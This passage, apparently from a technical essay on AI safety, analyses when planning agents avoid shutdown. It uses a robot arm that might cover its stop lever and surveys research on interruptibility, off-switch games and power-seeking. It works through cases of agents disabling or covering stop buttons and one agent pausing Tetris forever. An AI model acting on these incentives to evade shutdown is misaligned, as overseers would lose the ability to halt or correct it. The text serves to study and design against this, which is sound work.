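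A newer variant of AIXI uses harmless tampering as evidence. Suppose engineers attach an electrode to the hardware, and the arm sometimes goes left when the agent has calculated that it should go right. If the log lists "left" as the agent's action, ordinary AIXI treats it as somebody's poor choice and learns nothing about the hardware. The variant recalculates what it would have chosen at every past step and compares that with what the arm did in its camera images. From the mismatches, it learns that certain kinds of interference with the chip change what the arm does. This is much like logging commands alongside executed actions.

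This variant provably handles computable alterations of its actions as well as an ordinary AIXI would if the alterations were part of its environment. The argument that extends this result to the anvil is informal. If a small disturbance of the chip changes a few actions, a crushing blow will probably change all later ones, so the variant should avoid it. It could reach this conclusion without representing that the chip produces its choices.

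### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mathematics already leaves room for an ending. Some programs stop producing percepts or loop forever without producing another, and no algorithm can filter them all out because that would mean solving the halting problem. The probabilities that such a hypothesis assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. The technical name for a function of this kind is a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall,

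L = 1 − sum over *e* of ν(e | history, a),

as the probability that the agent dies at this step. If the cabinet's lever falls with probability 0.05, for instance, all the percepts together get 0.95, and L is 0.05.

Death in this sense means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The agent is a function that needs the latest percept to produce its next action, so its interaction with the environment ends if no percept arrives. This corresponds to halting the agent's computation. Cutting off its actuators is different because percepts would continue.

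Martin and colleagues compare this definition with a more familiar one, in which the agent enters a state that it can never leave. For any environment μ, they construct an environment μ' with one additional percept, "dead", whose probability at each step is the missing probability L. Once this percept appears, it repeats forever with a reward of 0. They prove that every policy has the same value in μ and μ', because each history in which the agent is alive contributes the same amount to the value in both environments and the "dead" percepts contribute nothing. Dreamer's continuation flag has a similar effect when it is 0.

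They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. Likewise, if the model used by the planner on the bench assigned the right missing probability to each situation, the planner would handle computation halts as well as if it had a detailed model of its own computer.

Because death is always worth exactly 0, much depends on how the designers scale the rewards, just as the size of the time penalty mattered for a planner trained on termination flags. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* has the weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 would be worth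 2 if it were safe, but the risk brings this down to

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the safe action is better.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Because the interaction can end, this reverses the ranking of the policies. Always taking action 1 is now worth −2, and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent does better by choosing the action that makes its own end more likely. If the interaction could never end, the subtraction would not change which policy is best.

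Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that knows its environment, leaving aside situations in which every action is worth zero. If rewards are never negative, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, death is the best possible outcome, and the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Designers can avoid this dependence on the sign of the rewards by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

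Martin and colleagues also suggest that this effect could serve as a tripwire against dangerous increases in capability, because an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it became capable enough to do so. They call the proposal tentative and accept that a suicidal agent would pose a safety risk of its own.

### What an agent learns by surviving

The missing probability helps only if the agent estimates it accurately, which is hard to do from experience. An agent can't observe its own death, so all its observations come from steps that it survived.

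Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely at the start, a hazard rate of 0.1 per step and a hazard rate of 0. After *n* survived steps, its belief in the hazard is

0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1).

| Steps survived | Belief in the hazard | Predicted chance of a halt at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

If the hazard is real, the true chance of a halt is 10% in every row.

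Martin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Any risky environment has a safe counterpart, which assigns the same relative probabilities to the percepts but scales them up to a total of 1. While the agent survives, its belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe one, and it falls after each step that carried a risk of death. They also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's predicted probability of death at the next step tends to zero along the actions it actually takes, no matter how large the real risk is. This stronger result relies on AIXI's particular prior.

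The update is sound. If half of 1,000 agents face the hazard, all 500 safe agents and about 61 of the others are still running after 20 steps. So 11% of the survivors face the hazard, which matches the probability each of them assigns to facing it. But an agent that does face the hazard gets no warning before it is halted.

An actuator cutoff provides much better evidence, because a single fall of the motor lever rules out a hazard rate of zero, and the planner is still running and can learn from it. The planner can learn from a computation halt only if somebody restarts it with its log intact, or trains a new model on recordings made by another device. A planner restarted with no record of the interruption would have the same evidence as one that had never stopped.

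Surviving lowers the agent's belief in a danger only if the agent has taken that risk. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and another, jumping off a cliff, is certain death. The agent never jumps, so "the cliff kills" and "nothing kills" predict exactly the same percepts for everything it does. If it starts with a 50% belief that the cliff is deadly, it keeps that belief however many steps it takes. AIXI can therefore become certain that it will not die while still giving a high probability to dying if it jumped. It becomes convinced that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving.

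The cabinet's lever can pose either kind of risk. If it sometimes falls by itself, each step in which it stays up makes the planner more confident that it won't fall. If it goes down only when the arm pushes it, and the arm never does, the planner's belief about what a push would do still comes only from its prior or its other training data.

Hutter has since, with Wyeth, questioned the interpretation of missing probability as death. *Value Under Ignorance* argues that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance. A program that stops producing percepts may only be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. On their alternative view, the hypothesis represents the set of all probability distributions that can be formed by dividing the missing probability among the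 possible continuations. Their method for computing expected utilities on this view gives AIXI's standard value function as a special case, so the choice of interpretation need not affect the agent's decisions, though it does affect whether the agent counts as having predicted a halt.

### Putting the agent into its own model

AIXI predicts its percepts but takes its actions as given. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* centres on Joint AIXI, a variant that predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, so the same laws can explain both. In principle, one of its hypotheses could be that a certain machine produces the actions and that they change or stop when something damages the machine.

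Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this simple approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail, even in an environment that only returns each action as the next percept. For some sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture does not have this problem in the same environment. They also prove that rescaling joint AIXI's predictions at each step so that they add up to 1 lets it eventually predict the percepts of any deterministic environment that keeps producing them, even if an adversary picks the actions.

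These results leave the main question open. The troublesome actions come from an adversary, and joint AIXI might never produce them if it chose its own actions. The positive result covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely to extend further. The rescaling also removes the missing probability that represents death in Martin and colleagues' account, so the rescaled agent would have to represent its death as a state with zero reward instead.

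Other variants include more of the agent in the world it models. Reflective AIXI uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which lets its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach, although it still assumes unlimited computation. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on both ideas. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and they predict their own actions along with their percepts. The main results concern agents that predict one another and cooperate, not agents that face a halt.

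Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, directly represents which computations are running. Kosoy explained it to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent has joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs. Where it cannot settle on a single probability distribution, it keeps a set of them and plans for the worst one. It judges that a program is running if the physical world would differ depending on whether the program outputs 0 or 1. If the agent knows its own source code, it can apply this test to itself. On the bench, the test distinguishes the two levers. After the motor lever has gone down, the planner's outputs no longer affect the arm, but they still change the computer's memory. After the cabinet has lost power, they change nothing. The control-authority test makes the same kind of comparison, but only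 for the arm.

### Leaving the self out on purpose

If a system needs a self-model to properly predict a halt to its computation, designers might try to build systems without one. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes proposed this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The oracle would learn to predict missing pieces of data, for instance from the whole internet, and its world model would contain no entity marked as "me". It might learn from news stories that a supercomputer in Mexico is running a famous AI oracle, but it would not conclude that it is that oracle. To find a cure for cancer, its users would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information can produce a first-person perspective, and that a system cannot seek to preserve itself if it does not know that it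 is a physical computation.

He later withdrew two of his supporting examples. The first was that any deterministic computation with a fixed input is self-unaware, which he decided did not fit his own definition. The second was an ideal computer that searches for the simplest program that predicts the internet. He realized that the question was whether the program it found would be self-unaware, which he called "not so obvious".

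Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that anyone who wants to predict the world benefits from knowing that they affect it. A system trained hard enough on prediction would therefore tend to build a self-model, whatever its designers had intended. Shah agreed that an oracle without a self-model would probably be safe, but he doubted that anyone knew how to build one or could tell in advance whether a given system would lack a self-model. Byrnes suggested in reply that a search through a large space of predictive models might, if done right, find one that did not reflect on itself, but he offered no method for checking whether training had produced such a model.

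A planner does not qualify for the proposal anyway. Byrnes counts a traditional reinforcement learning agent as self-aware because its models contain a special concept of "its own actions". In the planner's function f(s, a), the argument a represents those actions. Byrnes also notes that an agent built to be self-unaware would immediately start modelling itself. In his terms, a planner is self-aware in the respect that matters for an actuator cutoff, even if it represents nothing about the computer that runs it and chooses its actions.

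Another commenter questioned whether self-preservation requires a self-model, since evolution has produced a great deal of self-preserving behaviour without representing anything. Byrnes replied by distinguishing between repeating an action after it has turned out well and choosing it from the start by foresight. He argued that only the second, applied to causes and effects in the real world, is unusually dangerous. A planner chooses its actions by foresight, so his reply gives little reassurance about the arm.

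A December 2023 proposal was meant to make language-model agents "selfless" by filtering their output. The language model writes a thought, then checks whether it refers to the system itself, and repeats this until a thought passes. Since an action alone might not reveal its purpose, the agent must also explain each action before storing it in memory. The agent can add to this memory but never delete from it, and it shuts down if a check of the memory finds a self-reference. The author hopes that any self-referential plan will eventually leave a trace there.

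The author admits that the filter can't catch everything. An agent might produce the thought "prevent internet outages", which doesn't mention the agent, because an outage would stop it. Requiring an explanation should expose some of these cases, but the author says nobody can guarantee in general that a model will never attempt self-preservation. The proposal also excludes machines such as cars and household appliances, which often need to understand themselves.

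A robot arm belongs on that list, and it also shows why the filter would fail. Suppose a planner covered the motor lever and gave the explanation "when the lever goes down, no more parts reach the tray". This explanation is true and complete, and it doesn't mention the planner. A planner that had learned from films of other machines could also explain why it protected the cabinet without mentioning itself, by saying that arms stop when their cabinets lose power.

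## When a predicted halt changes the plan

A planner that covers the motor lever to keep parts reaching the tray has compared two predicted totals and picked the action with the larger one. Correctly predicting that the lever stops the arm changes the planner's choice only if the horizon and the score allow it, as in the first example, and the search tries an action that affects the lever.

### How far ahead the arm has to look

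Let *H* be the number of steps in the plan. If the arm leaves the lever alone, it can expect

19 × (1 − 0.95^H)

parts, which is the earlier formula with *H* in place of 20. Covering the lever takes three steps, and the lever stays up through all three with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. After that nothing can lower it, so covering is worth

0.857 × (H − 3).

| Horizon *H* | Parts if the lever stays bare | Parts if the arm covers it first |
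|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 14 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 15 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 14.6 |
| 40 | 16.6 | 31.7 |

At H = 15, the planner does better by covering the lever first. A planner that looks 14 steps ahead leaves the lever bare, even if its model of the lever, the relay and the motors is equally accurate. Replanning after every step doesn't help, because each new horizon ends before the cover has made up for the three missed parts.

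This calculation does not involve the concept of being switched off. If the lever instead opened a hatch under the tray, so that every later part was lost but the arm kept its power, all the numbers in the table would stay the same. A planner with H = 20 would cover the lever for the same reason.

The threshold depends on the hazard rate. If the lever falls with probability 0.01 per step instead of 0.05, covering it is worthwhile only when H is at least 29, so the planner does not cover it in a 20-step task. If the probability is 0.2 per step, covering the lever is worthwhile when H is at least 10.

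The planner doesn't need to be sure that the lever is connected, either. If the lever does nothing, leaving it alone yields 20 parts and covering it yields 17. At H = 20, covering it has the higher expected total if the planner assigns more than about 56% probability to the lever cutting the power. The planner that had seen nine out of ten similar levers stop a machine, and so estimated the probability at 83%, would expect 15.0 parts from covering the lever and 13.5 from leaving it alone.

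The planner described earlier, which rolls out five steps and adds a learned estimate for the other 15, can compensate for its short horizon. If the estimate is correct, it is 10.2 parts for a bare lever and 15 for a covered one. The predicted total for covering the lever is then 0.857 × (2 + 15) ≈ 14.6 parts, the same as with a 20-step horizon. But if no recording contains a covered lever, the estimate may well be 10.2 in both cases. The predicted total for covering then falls to 0.857 × (2 + 10.2) ≈ 10.5, and the planner leaves the lever bare even though its five-step rollouts are correct.

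The calculation also assumes that the planner evaluates at least one plan that covers the lever. Suppose the arm has 10 possible actions per step and only one sequence of three actions puts the cover on. If the planner draws action sequences uniformly at random, on average one in 1,000 will start with those three actions, so a batch of 300 has a 26% chance of containing such a sequence. Refining the best sequences, as V-JEPA 2's planner does, may not help much. A half-fitted cover gives no protection, and fitting it takes time that could have gone to a part or two, so refinement tends to move away from sequences that partly fit the cover.

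Finally, a predicted halt changes the plan only if it lowers the plan's score, which it may not do if the score counts only the final pose or if the rewards are negative.

### A program that paused Tetris

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a planner that avoids a bad ending without any concept of one. The planner plays Nintendo Entertainment System games using an emulator, a program that reproduces the console's behaviour, instead of a learned world model. It saves the state of the game, tries a sequence of button presses, looks at the result and restores the saved state, so its predictions are exact.

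The planner's score comes from the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. Murphy briefly recorded himself playing each game, and a second program searched the recording for groups of bytes whose values tend to go up, such as a points total or a position in the level. The planner counts increases in these bytes as progress. It doesn't use the picture on the screen, and it has no built-in definition of a life or of losing.

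Murphy's early versions show why the horizon matters. One looked a single frame ahead, a sixtieth of a second, and Mario at best twitched in place. Another looked ten frames ahead and moved him forward, but was bad at avoiding danger. Once Mario is running at a nearby enemy, it is too late to slow down or jump, and even his death barely changes the memory until the next screen appears. The final version keeps 40 candidate futures, each 50 to 800 frames long (up to about 13 seconds), and commits to ten frames at a time. Murphy notes that the longest futures must outlast the interval between Mario's death and his return, or the program can't properly avoid death.

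The program plays Tetris very badly, stacking pieces almost at random, perhaps because placing any piece earns a few points. Just before the next piece would end the game, it presses pause and never resumes. It could press pause because Murphy had done so to get through the menus in his recorded play, and the planner builds its possible futures from snippets of that recording.

In Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames until one of its random futures turned out well, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspects that a paused game looks like modest progress because some bytes, such as the position in the music, keep advancing. He did not check which bytes led the program to pause Tetris. Losing at Tetris is not quite a halt, since the program can still press buttons afterwards. But pausing to avoid the loss shares three features with covering the lever: a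 horizon that reaches the loss, a button that prevents it and a score that presumably drops if the game ends.

### Do most goals favour staying on?

The arm and the Tetris program each have one particular score, but in 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most scores favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates their theorem in simplified form and criticises what people have concluded from it.

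The theorem applies to a Markov decision process with finitely many states, a discount γ below 1 and rewards that depend only on the state. Each policy produces a pattern of visits, meaning the discounted number of times it visits each state. Suppose the set of patterns possible after action *a* contains a copy of the set possible after action *b*, with some states relabelled. Suppose also that no third action gives access to the same states. Then for most reward functions, *a* is at least as likely as *b* to be optimal.

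"Most" has a technical meaning here. If we take any reward function, or any probability distribution over a finite number of them, and shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour *a* as favour *b*.

For example, suppose an arm can either enter an "off" state or move to one of three positions, and must then stay there forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the optimal policy stays on in the other 18. This result depends on treating shutdown as a single state the arm can't leave, while staying on can lead to several states.

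Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and extends the results to a wide range of non-optimal decision-making procedures. The extension makes the results more relevant to real planners, which search only some of the possible plans.

The theorem compares being on with being off, so it does not imply that most arms would cover their levers. The arm is choosing between covering the lever now and carrying on with it uncovered. If it carries on, it can still cover the lever later. Which choice is better depends on the hazard rate, the horizon and the three missed parts. The theorem also assumes that the agent is right about what shuts it down, because it concerns policies that are optimal in the true environment.

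Thorstad mainly criticises the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He objects that the claim that they will resist shutdown is much weaker, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that resisting shutdown leads to taking resources at others' expense. His objections matter for the argument about disempowerment, but much less for an arm and a lever, where the behaviour in question is avoiding the halt.

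Thorstad's next objection does bear on halts. Suppose designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if agents would go there, designers have an easy way to remove them from the world. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do, and the original argument relied on that number.

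Thorstad also questions why shuffled rewards should matter. An agent acts on the reward function it has, and most of the shuffled versions may be impossible for its training to produce. He gives the example of helping an old lady across the street when he could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly escaped being a criminal. He thinks a superintelligent agent could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning and training data were imperfect.

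These are good objections to predicting behaviour by counting reward functions, but they don't change the arm's calculation. Its designers chose one known reward, a point per part, and covering the lever earns more points at H = 20. A planner trained only on moving objects also has no moral learning that could counteract that reward. Thorstad's objection does show that the result depends on the designers' choices, and several researchers have proposed choices that remove the halt from the plan.

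### Planning as if the button did nothing

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, leaves the reward unchanged and changes the model that the planner uses. He separates the *learning world*, in which the agent acts and collects data, from the *planning world*, a model the agent uses to choose its next action. Designers normally make the planning world as accurate as they can, but in counterfactual planning they deliberately make it wrong in one chosen respect.

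His design for a stop button works as follows:

1. The agent has a mode, either "go" or "stop". Pressing the button switches the mode to "stop" permanently.
2. In "go" mode, the agent takes the best action according to the planning world. In "stop" mode, it outputs the null action at every step.
3. The planning world has no mode. A rollout may include somebody pressing the button, but the planned actions after that still have their usual effects.

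The same mechanism can stop the agent after a fixed time or when its predicted score rises above a limit. Holtman intends the limit to protect against a sudden growth in the agent's power.

If the arm's stop worked this way, its planner would predict 20 parts placed with the button left alone and 17 with it covered, so the arm would leave the button alone. It would actually place 12.2 parts on average. It could have placed 14.6 by covering the button, so the design reduces output by about 2.4 parts per task.

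The reward function applies only to the planning world, where the button does not reduce the agent's reward. More intelligence makes the agent better at finding the best plan for that world, but does not give it a reason to prefer a different one. Holtman argues that people who expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to remove the button because it stands in the way of its reward are confusing the two worlds.

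This reply depends on where the stop takes effect. Holtman treats only the computer as the agent, and sensors and actuators as part of its environment. His button works inside the computer, where software replaces the agent's choice with the null action. The arm's lever opens a relay between the computer and the motors, so its effect is part of the environment. A world model trained on logged commands will learn that effect, which will then appear in the planning world like any other physics. To use Holtman's design with a physical cutoff, developers would have to find and remove the relay's effect in the learned model, or prevent the model from learning it.

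Holtman also describes an agent that plans only *N* steps ahead, however long it will run. At the usual hazard rate, a horizon of 14 steps would be short enough to keep the arm from covering its lever. If the lever fell more often, at a rate of 0.2 per step, that horizon would be too long.

The main drawback of leaving the button out of the plan is that the planner becomes indifferent to whether the button works. Holtman calls a planner indifferent to a variable if its expected score is the same whatever value the variable takes, so the planner has no reason to protect that variable. Suppose the handle of the arm's stop button sticks out over the tray. Wedging it in place would take one step and free enough room to place 1.1 parts per step instead of 1. The planner expects to place 19 × 1.1 = 20.9 parts if it wedges the handle and 20 if it doesn't, so it disables its own stop button.

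Holtman discusses a similar case with an input terminal, through which people can replace an agent's reward function. An ordinary planner that makes 10 paperclips per step would gain by entering a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. Holtman's version uses the current reward function for all future steps in the planning world, so the planner gains nothing by changing it. But the planner is indifferent only to the terminal's signal, and it might still use the terminal's metal for spare parts or paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the paperclip factory and supplying metal that is easier to get near the factory. This lowers the risk but does not give the planner a reason to protect the terminal.

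A false planning world can also affect behaviour in less obvious ways. In simulations that Holtman ran for earlier work, the people in the planning world had no working terminal and physically attacked the agent, so the real agent predicted this conflict when it planned. He also considers an agent that plans to threaten people into making paperclips. It might predict that threats work better once people can't reach the stop button, which would give it a reason to block the button even though the button doesn't affect its own planned actions. Errors in the learned model or random exploration could also lead an agent to damage the button, and Holtman concludes that no design can reduce the risk to zero.

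### Learning as if interruptions were over

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) deals with the same problem during learning. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns to treat these shutdowns as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors, which its designers did not want.

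Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. During the interruption, a second policy, such as "stand still", chooses the agent's actions, and the agent's history records them as its own. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions in training, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if there were no further interruptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) contrasts this with earlier proposals, which aimed to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals rather than in their behaviour.

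A small example with a discount of 0.5 shows the difference. An agent can earn 0.9 per step on a route where nobody interrupts it, worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 in total. It can also earn 1 per step on a second route, where interruptions sometimes force it to take a worthless action. The second route is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. An agent that counts interruptions therefore chooses the first route, while a safely interruptible agent values the second at 2 and chooses it.

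Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and the virtual version of Sarsa are safely interruptible, but ordinary Sarsa is not. Langlois and Everitt's Off-Switch results are consistent with this. Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state, so it covers pauses but not a permanent halt.

The result for planners is more limited. Orseau and Armstrong call AIXI "not a good candidate" for this kind of safe interruptibility. AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior and, without additional exploration, may never come close to the best policy for its actual environment. They prove their result for a different ideal planner, which keeps a fixed list of all computable deterministic environments. It picks the first one that fits its history, follows the best policy for that environment, and occasionally takes random actions for a while to test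 it. The average gap between its performance and the best uninterrupted policy's shrinks to zero.

This is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently capable planner must learn to resist interruption, but its setting is very different from the arm's. The planner is uncomputable, and the proof assumes a deterministic environment, while the arm's lever falls at random. The planner ignores interruptions because its history lists the executed actions. If the history listed commands instead, the planner would learn about the lever.

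Safe interruptibility also has drawbacks for the person at the button. Too many interruptions would keep the agent from exploring, so pressing the button works only with a certain probability, which rises towards 1 over time. In the proof for the planner, this probability is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step *t*. With natural logarithms, the button fails 22% of the time at step 100, 11% at step 10,000 and 7% at step one million. The agent also has to keep exploring for ever, and nothing prevents a random action from breaking the button.

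An agent that plans as if it will never be interrupted also can't prepare for an interruption. The arm might be holding a heavy part over something fragile when its power fails. Orseau and Armstrong leave open what to do about scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. Before such a shutdown, the agent should put its work into a state where stopping does little harm. This requires it to include the halt in its plan without trying to prevent it, and they think that may need a completely different solution.

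### Moving the interrupted agent into a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) change what the agent observes after someone presses the button. The physical robot stops, and a person can steer it by remote control. At the same moment, software replaces the agent's sensor readings with readings from a simulation of its surroundings and sends the agent's commands to a simulated body. The agent keeps working and collecting reward in the simulation, so it has no loss of reward to learn from.

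Hiding the button from an agent's sensors is not enough to keep it from avoiding interruption. An agent that learns by trial and error might lock a door, find that its trials last longer, and keep locking the door without ever detecting a button. Giving the agent extra reward for each interruption requires getting the amount right in every state, because too little leaves the agent a reason to disable the button and too much creates new incentives.

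They tested the idea with Q-learning in a small grid world. The agent earns 10 points for each step in a blue cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. Each trial lasts 1,000 steps. A simulated person walks around and regularly presses a button that moves the agent away from the blue cell. The agent can disable the button by going to it.

| Set-up | Reward per trial | Does the agent learn to disable the button? |
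|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions with the simulation | 9,967 | No |
| The same, but with an immediate return to the real world | 9,758 | No |

In the second row, the agent loses more than 40% of its reward and does nothing about it because it finished learning before anyone touched the button. In the third, it gives up 22 points to disable the button and avoid the later losses. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, but it disables the button here because the two set-ups record interruptions differently. The grid world records being moved away as something that happens to the agent.

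The 9,967 points with the simulation overstate the value of the agent's physical work. Its body spent 263 steps away from the blue cell or on its way back, while the agent collected rewards for work that nobody received. At a loss of 11 points per step, the physical work was worth only about 7,100 points.

If the agent returns from the simulation to the real world as soon as the person releases the button, it is far from the blue cell and loses reward on the way back. This version learned to disable the button every time when the button was in a slightly different place and there was no penalty for being outside the blue cell. Riedl and Harrison therefore let a frozen copy of the agent steer the body back while the original keeps learning in the simulation. The original takes over once the copy has reached a state with the highest reward it has ever encountered.

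A planner with a learned world model would be affected differently from these model-free agents. Its log would falsely show the arm placing parts after the lever goes down, so the model would learn that the lever does nothing, and the planner would predict 20 parts. Video of other machines stopping could still teach the model that the lever stops the arm. Holtman's planner, by contrast, can have an accurate model of the button and leave its effect out of the plan. The log would also include the sudden jump back to the real world. Riedl and Harrison expect a model to treat such jumps as noise if they are rare, but they did not test this.

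The method comes with no proof that it always works. It also depends on the agent mistaking a simulation for reality, which is much easier to arrange in a grid world than on a workbench. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to seek it. The method also assumes that the agent can neither observe nor change the circuits or code that reroute its signals. For the arm, those circuits would be physical objects on the bench, and a planner that learned what they do could include them in its rollouts.

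## What changes when the planner has no concept of the operator

Suppose a technician, rather than a weak spring, lowers the arm's lever. A planner trained on objects but not people can learn what lowering the lever does and how often it happens, but it cannot learn from physics alone why the technician lowers it or what she would do if she found it covered.

### Predicting presses from physical signs

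The hazard rate can depend on the state. Suppose a heat-sensing camera overlooks the bench, and in the log the lever goes down with probability 0.01 per step when nothing warm is nearby and 0.2 when a warm object is beside it. With nothing nearby, the planner predicts 18.0 parts over 20 steps if it leaves the lever alone and 16.5 if it covers it. If a warm object arrives and stays, it predicts 4.0 parts if it leaves the lever alone and 8.7 if it covers it. The arm therefore reaches for the cover when somebody walks up, although its model contains only a temperature and the rate at which the lever goes down.

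The simulated person in Riedl and Harrison's grid world is even simpler, a marker that moves counter-clockwise past the button. A model that predicts the marker's position has nothing more to learn about why the interruptions happen.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a real robot's world model to predict interventions. The robot has a hand with 16 joints, and an operator takes control by pressing a foot pedal. One output of the world model is the probability that the pedal will be down at the next step. During training, the policy receives a penalty for actions that raise this probability. In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the steps, compared with 11.3% for a version without the world model. With the pedal disabled, the robot opened the drawer in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for the version without the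 world model, so it had learned more than how to avoid interventions. However, the study had only one operator and one training run per task and method.

The operator followed a fixed rule of taking over only if the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its hold on the object. The model never received this rule. Yin and colleagues warn that its predictions inherit the operator's habits and threshold, and may need recalibration for a more or less cautious person. *MILE* (2025) directly models why a person intervenes. In that model, she probably intervenes if her own action would be considerably better than what she expects the robot to do, and the difference has to be larger if intervening takes more effort. If someone moved the pedal across the room, this model could immediately predict fewer interventions, while a learned hazard rate would need new data.

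Leike and colleagues explain that interruptions in the Off-Switch grid world keep the agent from colliding with warehouse workers, but the grid contains no workers. The direct route earns 42 points without an interruption and the detour to the button earns 38, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). An interrupted agent loses a point on each of 100 steps, so the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29. An agent that counts these losses gains 67 points on average by disabling the interruptions, and no collision can reduce that gain.

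### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that benefits from leaving its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. Its objective is to maximise *U*, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*'s value. It can act immediately, which includes disabling the switch, turn itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

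Suppose the arm could slide its whole tray to the other end of the bench. This is worth +10 with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 the tray has a crack that the technician can see but the camera can't, and the slide is worth −8. The options compare as follows:

| What the arm does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Slides the tray at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 |
| Waits, and the technician stops it if she sees a crack | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0 |
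| Waits, and the lever falls at random with probability 0.4 | 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68 |

The lever goes down 40% of the time in both of the last two rows. A planner could therefore know the hazard rate exactly and still make the wrong choice, because the rate does not show whether the presses are connected with the crack. A planner that models the presses as chance events loses the reason to wait, which was worth 3.2, but still has a reason to avoid the halt, from which it would lose 1.12 on average.

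Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove both results in general. If the human switches the robot off exactly when *U* is negative, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. If the switch-off is a chance event, like a lightning strike, the value of waiting lies between the expected value of acting and 0, so it can't exceed the better of the two.

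The robot in the game gains by waiting because it is uncertain about *U*. If it were certain that sliding the tray was worth 10, waiting for a perfect technician would also be worth 10, and waiting for one who sometimes made mistakes would be worth less. A planner with a fixed score of one point per part is never uncertain about the score, so it can learn from the technician's intervention only about physical outcomes that affect the score, such as a cracked tray. If she lowers the lever because the slide would scratch her bench, and scratches don't affect the score, even a perfect model of her reasons would give the planner no reason to wait. In such a case, adding a concept of the operator helps only if the score also depends on what she wants.

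An AI that knows more than the human can also have less incentive to allow shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even when it assists a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that their robot learns about *U* only from whether the human presses the switch. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. For example, the arm could cover the lever and hold the tray up to the camera.

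### Learning that presses coincide with bad outcomes

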